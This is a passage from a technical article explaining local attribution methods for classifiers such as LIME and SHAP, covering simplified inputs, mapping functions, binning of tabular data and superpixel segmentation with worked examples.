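# Local explanations of classifiers through simplified inputs

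## What a local explanation through simplified inputs is

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph or an email, and returns a score for each of several classes. A local explanation accounts for a single prediction, for example by identifying what in a photograph raised its score for "dog" and what lowered it. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) use a medical example to distinguish local methods, which explain an individual patient's diagnosis, from global methods, which explain the model's behaviour across a whole dataset.

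A common family of local methods divides the input into a short list of parts, switches parts off in many combinations and records the classifier's score each time. A simple model then summarizes these scores as one number per part. The best-known of these methods are LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), from 2016, and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), from 2017. In their general form, both use only the classifier's inputs and outputs, so the same procedure works for a neural network and a decision tree.

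### Why not one weight per pixel

A computer stores a photograph as a grid of numbers. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, trained a neural network to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. Its input is a square of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers in total.

When a classifier uses hundreds or thousands of features, a list of their weights would tell a person very little about why it made a particular prediction. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) argue in *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME, that one cannot reasonably expect users to understand a prediction to which so many features contribute, even if they can inspect every weight.

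The weights would also be tiny. *Exploring the interpretability of deep neural networks used for gravitational lens finding* (2021) studies networks that search astronomical images for galaxies whose gravity bends the light of objects behind them. Setting one pixel at a time to zero has a negligible effect on the score, and only larger masks yield a map that a person can interpret. The masks in that study included rings five pixels wide, because these images vary systematically with distance from the central galaxy. General-purpose software has to find the parts of an image without such knowledge of the subject.

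Text poses a different problem, because many classifiers represent each word as an embedding, a long list of numbers assigned during training. Even if a message has only a few dozen words, people can't interpret a weight on the 57th number of an embedding.

### The terms

A classifier f gives an input x a score f(x) for one class of interest, usually a probability. Someone interested in several classes repeats the explanation for each. Ribeiro and colleagues did this with a photograph that Google's Inception network had classified, with probabilities of 0.32 for "electric guitar", 0.24 for "acoustic guitar" and 0.21 for "Labrador". The guitar was acoustic, and the regions that LIME picked out for "electric guitar" suggested that the fretboard caused the mistake.

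A *simplified input*, z', is a list of zeros and ones with one entry for each part of x: 1 if the part is present, 0 if it is absent. The explained input has all its parts, so its simplified input, x', is all ones. Ribeiro and colleagues call a simplified input an "interpretable representation". In text the parts are typically words. In images they are usually *superpixels*, connected regions of similar pixels that count as one part each. Both the division of an image into superpixels and the algorithm that produces it are called segmentation. Tables need a more artificial definition of presence. For instance, a person's age may count as present if it lies in the same range as the age in the explained record, and as absent otherwise.

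The list belongs to one input only, so the third entry may stand for the grass in one photograph and a sleeve in the next. The list also limits what anyone can learn from the result. Sokol and Flach (2020) point out in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations* that the representation defines the question that the explanation answers. If a dog's whole face is one part, no explanation built on that part can show whether the eyes mattered more than the nose.

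An image classifier needs a full set of pixels, so the *mapping function*, h_x, turns the list of three zeros and ones into an image. It keeps the original pixels of each region marked 1 and fills each region marked 0 with a *replacement value*, such as black or a mean colour. Text is cleaner to handle because the function can leave out a word marked 0 instead of replacing it. When the list x' is all ones, the function returns the original input, so h_x(x') = x.

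The last piece is the *explanation model*, g, which many papers call the surrogate. It reads the zeros and ones directly and tries to reproduce the score that f gives to the corresponding image. In most methods g is linear:

g(z') = φ₀ + φ₁z'₁ + φ₂z'₂ + … + φ_M z'_M

Here M is the number of parts, and φ₀ is the output of g when every part is absent. Each part that is present adds a number φᵢ, positive or negative, called its *attribution*. Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey such methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. They treat attribution as the narrow problem of dividing a single prediction into contributions, and explanation as a wider category that includes, for example, rules and comparisons with similar cases.

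*Local fidelity* is the degree to which g reproduces the scores of the classifier f on patterns near the explained input, meaning patterns with few parts missing. Ribeiro and colleagues require only local fidelity because a simple model can rarely match f everywhere. They warn that a feature with great influence on the classifier in general may have none on the prediction being explained, and vice versa.

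### The procedure

*What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) explains why a network gave a photograph a high score for "lion". With its default settings, which the paper describes in detail, the LIME software produces such an explanation in the following steps.

1. **Divide the image into parts.** The software groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour into superpixels. One of the photographs in the paper breaks up into 72 of them. The classifier plays no role at this stage, so the regions may or may not correspond to anything that affects its score.
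2. **Draw on/off patterns.** Seventy-two parts allow 2⁷² patterns, nearly five sextillion, and no one can try them all. The software draws 1,000 at random, tossing a fair coin for each superpixel, so that about half the regions are absent from a typical pattern.
3. **Map each pattern back to an image.** The mapping function keeps the superpixels that are on and paints each of the others in its own mean colour. This yields 1,000 altered copies of the photograph.
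4. **Query the classifier.** It scores every copy for the class "lion", exactly as it would score any other image.
5. **Fit the explanation model.** A linear regression finds the numbers that best predict the 1,000 scores from the 1,000 patterns. A *locality kernel* gives patterns with few missing parts more say in the fit.
6. **Read off the weights.** Each superpixel now has an attribution. The software usually highlights the five with the largest positive values, and the user looks to see whether they cover the lion.

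The fourth step takes most of the computing time, since the classifier has to run once for every pattern. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues used a laptop to explain a prediction by a random forest, a classifier that combines the predictions of many decision trees. With 1,000 trees and 5,000 patterns, this took under three seconds. Explaining a prediction by the Inception network took around ten minutes.

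The procedure for text is the same, with words in place of superpixels. Only the first and third steps depend on the kind of input. From the fifth step on, the software works with rows of zeros and ones and a column of scores, and the rows don't show whether a 0 stands for a missing word or a superpixel painted brown.

### A running example

The numbers in this example are invented. A photograph of a dog on a lawn is segmented into three regions: the dog's face (A), its ears (B), and the grass (C). Three regions allow only eight patterns, so sampling is unnecessary.

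| Regions present | Simplified input z' (A, B, C) | "Dog" score, f(h_x(z')) |
|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0, 0) | 0.05 |
| A | (1, 0, 0) | 0.40 |
| B | (0, 1, 0) | 0.20 |
| C | (0, 0, 1) | 0.05 |
| A and B | (1, 1, 0) | 0.85 |
| A and C | (1, 0, 1) | 0.45 |
| B and C | (0, 1, 1) | 0.25 |
| A, B and C | (1, 1, 1) | 0.90 |

The bottom row is the photograph itself. The top row is a picture with replacement values everywhere, and it still gets 0.05 because the classifier returns a score for any image.

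The grass matters little. It adds 0.05 to the score when the face or the ears are visible and nothing otherwise. The effect of the face depends more on what else is visible. It raises the score by 0.35 on an otherwise blank picture, from 0.05 to 0.40, but by 0.65 when the ears and the grass are visible, from 0.25 to 0.90. The ears behave in the same way, adding 0.15 on a blank picture and 0.45 when the face and the grass are visible. The classifier evidently responds to a face with ears more strongly than the separate effects of the two would suggest. A linear explanation model assigns only one number to each region, so its number for the face has to summarize several different increases, and the methods of this family differ in how they choose it.

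### Origins

The idea of removing something to see what changes is much older than machine learning, and Covert and colleagues connect it with the method of difference in John Stuart Mill's philosophy of science. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, knew of two earlier methods that could explain any classifier, one by Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko (2008) and the other by Lemaire and colleagues (2008). Both methods changed one feature at a time, averaged the resulting predictions, and took the difference from the original prediction as that feature's contribution.

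Even in early work, it was difficult to run a classifier without one of its input values. One option is to train a new classifier for every combination of missing features, but that takes a great deal of time. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009) recounts that Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko instead proposed neutral values, which require an estimate of how the possible values are distributed. Image methods use replacement values for the same purpose.

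Removing features one at a time can give badly wrong results. Štrumbelj and Kononenko give the example of the logical expression "1 OR 1", which is true if at least one of its two values is 1. Masking either value alone leaves the result certain to be true, so the one-at-a-time rule finds that neither contributes anything, even though the expression is true only because of them. In the dog example, the same rule overstates the contributions. Hiding only the face lowers the output by 0.65 and hiding only the ears lowers it by 0.45, a total of 1.10, but the outputs for the complete photograph and the blank one differ by just 0.85. Štrumbelj and Kononenko instead considered every subset of the features and divided the result among the features using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory. Because the number of subsets doubles with each added feature, they estimated the answer from a random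 sample.

Explanations of images also needed parts larger than single pixels. *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016) objects to the approach of Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko on the ground that a neural network's prediction will hardly change when one pixel is unknown. Zeiler and Fergus had already hidden larger regions by sliding a grey square across a photograph and recording the classifier's output at each position. When the square hid a dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply, and the most probable label became "tennis ball" if a ball in the same picture was still visible. However, the square had a fixed shape that did not follow the outlines of objects.

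In 2016, LIME separated the features a model uses from the features a person sees in the explanation. Earlier methods had mostly explained a classifier in terms of its own inputs, even when these were numerous or hard to interpret. Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a random forest's classification of a product review through the words of the review, although the model's only input was averaged word embeddings. They also explicitly limited the length of the explanation, to ten words or regions in several of their experiments.

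A year later, Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* and proposed treating any explanation of a prediction as a model itself. They introduced the general terms "explanation model" and "simplified inputs", along with the mapping function h_x, and showed that six existing methods, including LIME, all use the linear form of g above. Two of the six, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, appear very different from LIME because they pass contributions backwards through the layers of a neural network. Covert and colleagues later brought 26 methods that work by removing features, some of them global, into a common framework. They showed that these methods differ in how they remove features, which model behaviour they study and how they summarise each feature's influence.

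Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, counted 21,343 papers that had cited LIME by January 2025, many of which modify the method. Attribution methods still often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean that both put the features in the same order. They hold that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that for methods based on Shapley values the most consequential choice is often how to define a feature's absence.

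## Mapping simplified inputs back to original inputs

The mapping function h_x turns each simplified input into an input the classifier can score. If the input being explained has M parts, h_x takes a list of M zeros and ones (an element of {0,1}^M) and returns a photograph, a text or a row of a table.

The explanation model g depends on the classifier f only through the 2^M scores f(h_x(z')), one for each pattern z'. Two classifiers that give the same scores to every altered copy of a photograph therefore get the same explanation, even if they disagree about every other photograph. Changing the mapping function h_x can also change the explanation of a given prediction.

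### How h_x restores the original input

The simplified version of the explained input, x', consists entirely of ones. A photograph of a lion and a photograph of a kitchen therefore have the same x' if each is divided into 72 superpixels. Yet h_x(x') = x holds for both because, as Lundberg and Lee explain, h_x is specific to the current input, even though x' may contain less information than x. The function for the lion photograph stores its pixels and the outlines of its superpixels, and x' only selects from them.

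The function for the lion can therefore produce only versions of that one photograph. Sokol and Flach (2024), in *Interpretable representations in explainable AI*, the published version of their earlier preprint, call the simplified inputs of images and texts "implicitly local" for this reason. For a text, the function has to store the word order and any changes the software made to the words beforehand, such as reducing them to their stems.

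The six methods that Lundberg and Lee bring together all use the same linear form for g, but several of them define h_x differently. The same weight can therefore mean different things, depending on what a zero in the simplified input stands for. In DeepLIFT, it stands for a reference value that the user chooses as typical and uninformative. In layer-wise relevance propagation, it stands for the number 0. In Shapley regression values, an older method for linear models, a zero excludes the input from the model altogether, which requires training a new model for every combination of inputs.

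### Which way h runs

Papers differ on the direction of h. Lundberg and Lee define it as the map from zeros and ones to an input, x = h_x(x'). But in their theorem on computing Shapley values by regression, the classifier receives h_x⁻¹(z'), as if h_x mapped inputs to zeros and ones. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) consistently uses h for the step from an input to its simplified form and h⁻¹ for the way back. Ribeiro and colleagues have no symbol for the step back to an input and write only that they recover the sample in its original representation. Below, h_x always maps zeros and ones to an input, and the opposite step is called the *forward map*.

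The distinction matters in practice because some methods need only one of the two directions. LIME starts from patterns of zeros and ones when it explains an image, so it needs h_x but not a way to describe other images as such patterns. PatternLocal, proposed by Gjølbye and colleagues, needs this reverse mapping. It uses the training data to correct the weights from LIME or a similar method, which means expressing many other inputs in terms of the same parts. The method therefore assumes a simplification that all the inputs share. This is reasonable for images with a common layout, where the top left corner always shows the same kind of thing. It is not reasonable for a collection of holiday photographs, where the third superpixel of one picture has no counterpart in the next.

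### Images

For images, Gjølbye and colleagues write the mapping function as a single formula:

z = x ⊙ B(z') + r ⊙ (1 − B(z'))

Here z is the altered image, x is the original, r holds a replacement value for every pixel, and ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The function B expands z', a list of M zeros and ones, to the size of the image by copying each region's entry to all the pixels in that region. The first term keeps the original pixels where B(z') is 1, and the second term fills in the replacement values where it is 0.

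An image of four grey pixels is enough to show the calculation. Suppose that the pixels have the values 200, 180, 40 and 60, on a scale from 0 for black to 255 for white. The first two form the left region and the last two form the right region. With the mean shade of each region as the replacement value, r = (190, 190, 50, 50). For the pattern z' = (1, 0), which keeps the left region and switches off the right one, the steps are:

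1. Copy the bits to the pixels: B(z') = (1, 1, 0, 0).
2. Keep the pixels of the left region: x ⊙ B(z') = (200, 180, 0, 0).
3. Fill in the right region: r ⊙ (1 − B(z')) = (0, 0, 50, 50).
4. Add the two: z = (200, 180, 50, 50).

| Pattern z' (left, right) | Image h_x(z') |
|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (200, 180, 40, 60) |
| (1, 0) | (200, 180, 50, 50) |
| (0, 1) | (190, 190, 40, 60) |
| (0, 0) | (190, 190, 50, 50) |

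In a colour picture, each pixel has three values, and all three receive the bit of their region. *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023), which proposes a more general version of LIME, uses the same formula without B because it treats x as a list of regions from the start.

The table lists every image that an explanation of this picture could use. Four pixels with 256 shades each allow about 4.3 billion images, and h_x can produce four of them. Tan and colleagues describe the images h_x can produce as the corners of a box, with the original x at one corner and the replacement r at the opposite one. LIME queries the classifier only at these corners.

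Most of the corners are far from the original. On photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, Tan and colleagues measured LIME's altered copies to be about 0.7 times as far from the original as an entirely black image is. Simple arithmetic gives a similar figure. If black replaces half the regions and every region contributes equally to the squared length of x, the squared distance is half that squared length, so the ratio of the distances is the square root of 0.5, or about 0.71. Such a copy is "near" the explained input only in the sense that the two share some regions.

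The box also extends in only one direction. With black as the replacement value, no altered copy is ever brighter than the original at any pixel, so the fit contains no information about what the classifier does when a region becomes brighter. Tan and colleagues consider this a bias towards the replacement value and propose drawing samples from a distribution around x that doesn't involve r. One method that fits their framework is SmoothGrad, which adds random noise to every pixel. Its mapping function is z = x + z', where z' is a list of random numbers. The samples can then be arbitrarily close to x and lie on all sides of it. However, the weights now describe how the score reacts to small disturbances rather than the presence or absence of anything, which is less useful to someone who wants to know whether the dog's ears mattered.

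In their preprint, Sokol and Flach treat the mappings for images and texts as one-to-one, provided that the regions and the replacement values stay fixed. Each pattern then produces a different image, so one can recover the pattern from the image. The exception is a region that already looks like its replacement. If both pixels on the right of the example had the value 50, their mean would also be 50, and the patterns (1, 1) and (1, 0) would produce identical images. The classifier would return the same scores for both, however much it relied on that region.

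Some classifier behaviour cannot be explained by any choice of image regions. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". Every superpixel of such a photograph has the same tint, so switching superpixels off cannot remove the tint while leaving the scene intact. A different mapping function could, because the definition does not require each part to be a region. For example, a single bit could stand for the tint, with 0 converting the picture to neutral colours. But someone would have to suspect the tint before building such a function, and the usual software offers only regions.

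### Text

Words are easy to switch off because the mapping function can delete them from the text. Sokol and Flach attribute this advantage to the classifiers rather than to the simplified inputs, since text classifiers generally accept inputs of varying length. The simplified input also stays manageable in size because it never has more entries than the explained text has words, even if the classifier has a vocabulary of many thousands of words.

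Besides single words, the parts can be word stems, which let "navigate" and "navigating" share an entry, or groups of words, adjacent or not, as Sokol and Flach mention. They can also be whole phrases or sentences. Longer parts make the list shorter, so fewer patterns cover it, and each altered text reads more naturally, but the explanation is coarser.

*LimeOut* (2020), a paper on using explanations to make classifiers fairer, includes a product review that begins "Great easy to set up" and continues "Little difficult to navigate and the instructions are non-existent". A simple statistical classifier gives the review a 0.68 probability of being positive. The review has 14 words but only 13 entries in a *bag of words*, the representation that Ribeiro and colleagues chose for text, because a bag of words has one entry for each distinct word and "to" occurs twice. In Lundberg and Lee's mapping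 function for this representation, a 1 restores a word's original count and a 0 sets the count to zero. Switching off "to" therefore deletes it from both "easy to set up" and "difficult to navigate".

A bag of words assigns one weight to all occurrences of a word. This matters little for "to", but if a review calls the screen "good" and the battery "not good", the two occurrences of "good" affect the prediction in opposite directions. Giving every position in the text its own entry allows them to have separate weights. In the product review, this raises the number of patterns from 8,192 to 16,384.

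The loss of word order is subtler. The reviews "not bad, actually good" and "not good, actually bad" contain the same four words. If the classifier reads words in sequence, h_x must store and restore their order so that the classifier receives a proper text and h_x(x') = x still holds. But no pattern rearranges the words, and the explanation consists of one number for each word, so it can show that "not" mattered without showing which word it negated. Sokol and Flach suggest adding groups of adjacent words as parts, so that "not bad" can have its own weight.

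Deleting a word can also change the meaning of the words that remain. Without "Little", the second sentence of the product review describes something as "difficult to navigate", which is harsher than the original. The classifier's output for that pattern reflects both the absence of "Little" and the greater force of "difficult". This problem does not arise for a classifier that ignores word order and treats each word separately.

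Single-word explanations can be very informative for classifiers that use individual words as features. Ribeiro and colleagues trained such a classifier to distinguish newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it classified 94% of held-out messages correctly. The explanation of one prediction gave large weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Because the explanation used the same features as the classifier, little could be lost in mapping one to the other.

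*An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) supports this impression mathematically. It derives an exact formula for the weights that LIME approaches as the number of sampled patterns grows, so the weights can be studied without sampling noise. For linear classifiers and simple decision trees, the paper finds that the explanations are meaningful. It also finds that the weights are linear in the classifier, so if a classifier averages the scores of two others, its explanation is the average of theirs. This follows from the least-squares fit because, for given patterns and their importance in the fit, each weight is a fixed linear combination of the recorded scores. The paper leaves even approximate results for more complex classifiers to future work, so the guarantees don't extend to neural networks that read words in context.

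### Tables

Sokol and Flach doubt that a table always needs a simplified form, because people often already understand its columns. It does need one if the explanation uses the on/off pattern, and then someone has to decide what it means for a number to be absent.

Counting a value as present only if it equals the value in the explained row works well for categories, such as a country, but gives odd results for numbers. If the explained food contains 70 grams of sugar per 100 grams, 71 grams would count as "absent", just as 0 grams would. People think in broader terms, such as "high sugar content". The usual solution is to divide the range of each numeric column into bins and count a value as present if it falls in the same bin as the value in the explained row. In an example from Sokol and Flach's preprint, the explained row has the value 6.5, and the bins are "below 5", "5 to 7" and "7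 and above". A row with the value 5.2 gets a 1 because it falls in the same bin, while rows with the values 4.9 and 30 get a 0.

This forward map loses information twice. When the software puts values into bins, 5.2 and 6.5 become the same. When it then converts the bins to zeros and ones, "below 5" and "7 and above" also become the same. With two columns of three bins each, the possible rows fall into nine rectangular cells, but only four patterns exist:

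| Pattern | Meaning | Cells |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | both values in the explained row's bins | 1 |
| (1, 0) | only the first value in its bin | 2 |
| (0, 1) | only the second value in its bin | 2 |
| (0, 0) | neither value in its bin | 4 |

The loss grows quickly with the number of columns. By default, LIME divides each column into quartiles, four ranges that each hold a quarter of the data. Ten columns then produce 1,048,576 cells but only 1,024 binary patterns, and the pattern of ten zeros covers 59,049 of the cells.

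Merging cells can erase the boundary that the explanation should describe. Sokol and Flach construct a case in which the bins follow the classifier closely. In one row of cells, the explained cell has one red-class neighbour on its left and two green-class neighbours on its right. Converting the cells to zeros and ones gives all three neighbours the same pattern, so the difference between left and right is lost.

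Software usually computes the bins once from the whole dataset and uses them for every row it explains. Sokol and Flach compare this to dividing one photograph into superpixels and reusing the same outlines on unrelated photographs. A bin boundary that suits the whole dataset may be far from the values at which the classifier's prediction changes near the explained row.

#### Random draws on the way back

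Because many rows share the same pattern, h_x has no unique row to return. Sokol and Flach describe how an explanation program chooses one. For a 0, it picks one of the other bins at random, then draws a number from that bin, for example from a bell-shaped distribution fitted to the training data in the bin. For a 1, the bin is fixed, but the program still has to draw a number within it.

As a result, even h_x(x') = x no longer holds. The pattern of all ones may map to a row with the value 5.3 or 6.9 when the explained row has 6.5. The explanation therefore covers a whole cell of the table, so two customers whose data fall in the same cell get the same explanation, apart from differences due to chance.

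The random draws used to represent an "absent" value can change the sign of its weight. Suppose a classifier's score depends on a single column and is 0.9 below 5, 0.5 from 5 up to 7, and 0.1 from 7 upwards. If the explained value is 6.5, its weight is the average score with the value in the middle bin minus the average score with the value outside it. If 12 of 20 draws for "absent" fall below 5 and 8 fall at 7 or above, the second average is 0.58 and the weight is −0.08. If 8 fall below 5 and 12 fall at 7 or above, the second average is 0.42 and the weight is +0.08. Two runs of the same program on the same row can therefore give opposite results for whether the value raised or lowered the score.

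More draws would remove the disagreement but wouldn't improve the explanation. If the two outer bins are equally likely to be drawn, the weight converges to zero, even though the classifier uses only this column. The pattern doesn't distinguish between the two sides, so the high score on one and the low score on the other average out, however many samples are drawn.

A program can avoid the random step when working with tables because rows, unlike pixels or letters, are easy to generate directly. It can draw complete rows near the explained one, query the classifier on them, and use the forward map to find and record each row's pattern. Sokol and Flach recommend this order because it makes explanations more stable. However, drawing rows directly requires a separate rule to keep them nearby, whereas drawing patterns at random automatically gives a varied sample tied to the explained cell.

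#### How the weights depend on the sample

Even if the draws caused no problems, a linear explanation model would still depend on something unrelated to the classifier. Sokol and Flach show this for *ordinary least squares*, the plain form of linear regression, which chooses the weights that minimize the sum of squared errors.

Take two columns, and let n₁₁, n₁₀, n₀₁ and n₀₀ be the numbers of sampled rows with each of the four patterns, n in total. A least-squares fit has to match the classifier's average score over all the rows, over the rows with the first value in its bin, and over the rows with the second value in its bin. If ȳ, ȳ₁ and ȳ₂ are these averages, their result amounts to three equations:

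φ₀ + [(n₁₁ + n₁₀)/n] φ₁ + [(n₁₁ + n₀₁)/n] φ₂ = ȳ

φ₀ + φ₁ + [n₁₁/(n₁₁ + n₁₀)] φ₂ = ȳ₁

φ₀ + [n₁₁/(n₁₁ + n₀₁)] φ₁ + φ₂ = ȳ₂

The equations depend on the classifier only through the three averages on the right. The other terms are proportions of sampled rows, and the averages also depend on how many rows fall into each group.

Consider an invented loan classifier that returns 0.9 if an applicant's income and age are both in the same bins as in the explained application, and 0.1 in all other cases. The two columns play identical roles. The solution of the equations nevertheless ranks them differently for different samples:

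| Rows: both / income only / age only / neither | Weight of income | Weight of age |
|---|---|---|
| 100 / 100 / 100 / 100 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 100 / 300 / 100 / 100 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| 100 / 100 / 300 / 100 | 0.48 | 0.32 |

The proportions matter here because the effect of each column depends on the other, as it often does in classifiers complex enough to need an explanation. They would make no difference if the classifier added a fixed amount for income and another for age. A locality kernel doesn't remove the problem. If it depends only on the pattern, it has the same effect as changing the number of rows with each pattern.

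Someone could exploit this. Sokol and Flach compare two ways of binning the same data, one based only on how the rows are spread and the other fitted to the classifier's boundary. In the first, the explained cell holds 4 of the 8 rows that share its first bin and 4 of the 12 that share its second, or one half and one third. Adding three rows to each of two cells in the second binning gives the same proportions, 5 of 10 and 5 of 15. In a model without the constant φ₀, and with equal average scores, the two explanations are identical even though the second binning describes the classifier far better. A person can also change the explanation without changing the classifier, by adding rows or moving a bin boundary.

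They argue that rows with the pattern (0, 0) can influence only the constant φ₀, since both weights are multiplied by zero there, but a change in φ₀ forces the weights to adjust too. If the loan classifier returned 0.5 instead of 0.1 for applicants with neither value in its bin, the weights in the first row of the table would fall from 0.40 to 0.20. In a model without the constant, such rows have no influence.

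Sokol and Flach's advice on the number of bins is still sound. A pattern records only whether a value lies inside or outside the explained row's bin, so the two boundaries of that bin matter most. They see little benefit in using more than three bins per column (the explained row's bin and one on either side). They also suggest closing the outer bins at both ends so that extreme values don't dominate the "absent" group.

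#### Bins from decision trees

Quartiles depend only on how the data are spread, not on the classifier. Sokol and Flach propose learning the cells with a *decision tree*, a model that repeatedly splits the data by questions such as "is the value below 5?". Each final group, or leaf, is a rectangular cell. For an explanation, training would choose the splits that make the classifier's scores near the explained row as uniform as possible within each leaf.

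To compare the two approaches, they measured how uniform the cells were on four public datasets. Two involve classifying wines and breast tumours, and two involve predicting a number, either house prices in Boston or the progression of diabetes. For classes they used the *Gini impurity*, the sum of p(1 − p) over the classes, where p is the share of a class in the cell. It is 0 if all the rows in the cell belong to one class and 0.5 if two classes have equal shares. For numbers they used the average squared deviation from the cell's mean. Both overall scores gave larger cells more weight. They ran the test globally, on the whole dataset, and locally, making new bins for each row from its neighbourhood, which extended to 30% of the greatest distance between any two rows.

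On all four datasets, trees reached a similar uniformity with a fraction of the patterns that the quartile method used, especially in the local version. Trees also compared well with the quartile cells before the conversion to zeros and ones, when these still hold more detail. For the two datasets with numerical outcomes, Sokol and Flach report how many leaves a tree needed to do better than those cells:

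| Dataset | Version | Leaves in the tree | Quartile cells in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | global | 80 | 441 |
| Boston house prices | local | 64 | 337 |
| Diabetes | global | 224 | 428 |
| Diabetes | local | 112 | 245 |

A tree needs less than a fifth as many cells for house prices and about half as many for diabetes. The comparison favours trees in one respect, because their training minimizes the same quantity that the test measures, and the test used the training data. A tree with enough leaves was therefore bound to win, so the number of leaves it needed is more informative than the fact that it won. The experiment also used the true outcomes in the datasets instead of a classifier's predictions. Sokol and Flach argue that this doesn't affect the comparison, since any labelling can show how well a set of cells follows it, but it means that the figures don't measure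 the quality or stability of finished explanations.

A leaf may combine conditions on several columns, and every row belongs to exactly one leaf, so unlike cells are no longer merged. But the leaves do not provide a separate on/off entry for each column that a linear model could weight. Sokol and Flach therefore recommend using the tree itself as the explanation model for tables.

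## Dividing an image into superpixels

For tables, Sokol and Flach use a decision tree to place the cell boundaries where the target values change. Software for images usually divides them by the colours and positions of their pixels alone, without using the classifier.

LIME's software uses the quickshift algorithm by default. SLIC (simple linear iterative clustering) is a common alternative and is easier to understand.

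### SLIC

SLIC describes each pixel by five numbers, three for its colour and two for its position. It then applies a version of k-means, a general method for sorting points into k groups around k centres. The steps, as Schallner, Rabold and colleagues explain in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019), are these:

1. **Place the centres.** The user chooses k, the approximate number of regions. The algorithm spreads k centres over the image in a regular grid with a spacing of S = √(N/k), where N is the number of pixels. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels and k = 49, S is 32.
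2. **Move them off the edges.** Each centre shifts to the point in its immediate surroundings, a square of 3 by 3 pixels, where the colour changes least.
3. **Assign the pixels.** Each pixel joins the nearest centre, by a distance that combines colour and position. A centre competes only for pixels in a square of side 2S around it.
4. **Update the centres.** Each centre moves to the average colour and position of its pixels.
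5. **Repeat.** Steps 3 and 4 alternate until the centres barely move.
6. **Tidy up.** Pixels that have ended up cut off from their region join a neighbouring one.

The restriction in step 3 leaves an average pixel within reach of about four centres, so it needs four comparisons instead of 49. The amount of computation stays the same however many regions the user asks for.

The distance between a pixel and a centre is

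D = √(d_c² + (d_s/S)² m²)

where d_c is the difference in colour, d_s is the distance in the image, and m is a number that the user sets. Suppose that S is 32 and a pixel lies between two centres. Centre A is 16 pixels away and differs from the pixel by 20 units of colour. Centre B is 24 pixels away but differs by only 5 units. With m = 10, the distances are 20.6 to A and 9.0 to B, so the pixel joins B, which has the more similar colour. With m = 40, they are 28.3 and 30.4, and the pixel joins A. A low m therefore gives ragged regions that follow the colours closely, and a high m gives compact regions of similar size.

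### Quickshift

Quickshift places the pixels in a similar space of colour and position, but it uses no centres and no k. It measures how crowded the space is around each pixel. A pixel in the middle of a blue sky has many close neighbours because the pixels around it are also blue, while a pixel on the edge of a wing has few. The algorithm links every pixel to the nearest one in a denser spot, then removes all links longer than a set maximum. Pixels that are still linked, directly or through others, form a region.

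An example with seven invented pixels can show this, using a line in place of the five dimensions. A pixel's density is the number of pixels within a distance of 1, including itself.

| Position | Density | Nearest denser pixel | Length of link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 7 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 7 | 1 |
| 7 | 4 | none | – |
| 7.5 | 3 | 7 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 3 | 7 | 1 |

If the maximum length is 5, the link from 1 to 7 is removed, leaving two regions: the three pixels on the left and the four on the right. If it is 10, the link stays and all seven pixels form a single region. If it is 0.8, only the pixels at 7 and 7.5 stay together, so there are six regions.

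A user can thus make the regions larger or smaller but cannot set their exact number, which Schallner and colleagues consider a drawback. In the first example of LIME, the lion photograph's colours and the software's settings determined that it would be divided into 72 superpixels.

### Felzenszwalb, watershed and plain grids

The algorithm of Felzenszwalb and Huttenlocher (2004) starts with every pixel as its own region and merges neighbouring regions, with the goal of keeping differences small within each region and large between adjacent ones. Users cannot directly set the number of regions, and region sizes vary widely. For example, a clear sky can become one large region and a patch of gravel many small ones.

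The watershed algorithm treats the image as a landscape whose height at each point is the local change in colour, so uniform areas are valleys and edges are ridges. Water rises from a set of starting points, and each basin it fills becomes a region. The compact version also takes into account a pixel's distance from the starting point, which makes the regions more even in size.

A grid cuts the image into equal rectangles regardless of its content, so a rectangle may contain half an ear and some lawn. But the user knows exactly how many parts there will be, and each cell covers the same place in every image.

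### The number of regions

Fifty regions allow 2⁵⁰ patterns, about 1.1 quadrillion, of which a sample of 1,000 covers roughly one in a trillion. A linear explanation model has only 51 numbers to estimate, one per region and the constant φ₀, so the sample still provides about 20 scores for each. But 1,000 scores couldn't determine a separate effect for each of the 1,225 pairs of regions, such as the extra score that the dog's face and ears produce together.

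More regions give a finer explanation, but they leave fewer scores for estimating each weight and make some replacement values less effective. Sokol and Flach divided 100 ImageNet photographs into 5 to 40 regions with SLIC, hid random sets of regions, and measured the drop in the top class's probability under Inception v3, a later version of Google's network. Replacing each region with its own mean colour hid less as the regions became smaller, because small regions tend to be nearly uniform already. Solid colours such as black did not have this problem.

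### Comparison with regions marked by people

In 2019, Schallner and colleagues tested whether the choice of superpixel algorithm affects an explanation. They trained ResNet-50, a widely used image network, to recognize blood cells infected with malaria, and it classified 96.4% of the test images correctly. They then took 100 images of infected cells, each with a single visible sign of the parasite, and marked the relevant area by hand. The network recognized 85 of the cells as infected. For these, they compared the hand-marked area with the region LIME weighted most heavily.

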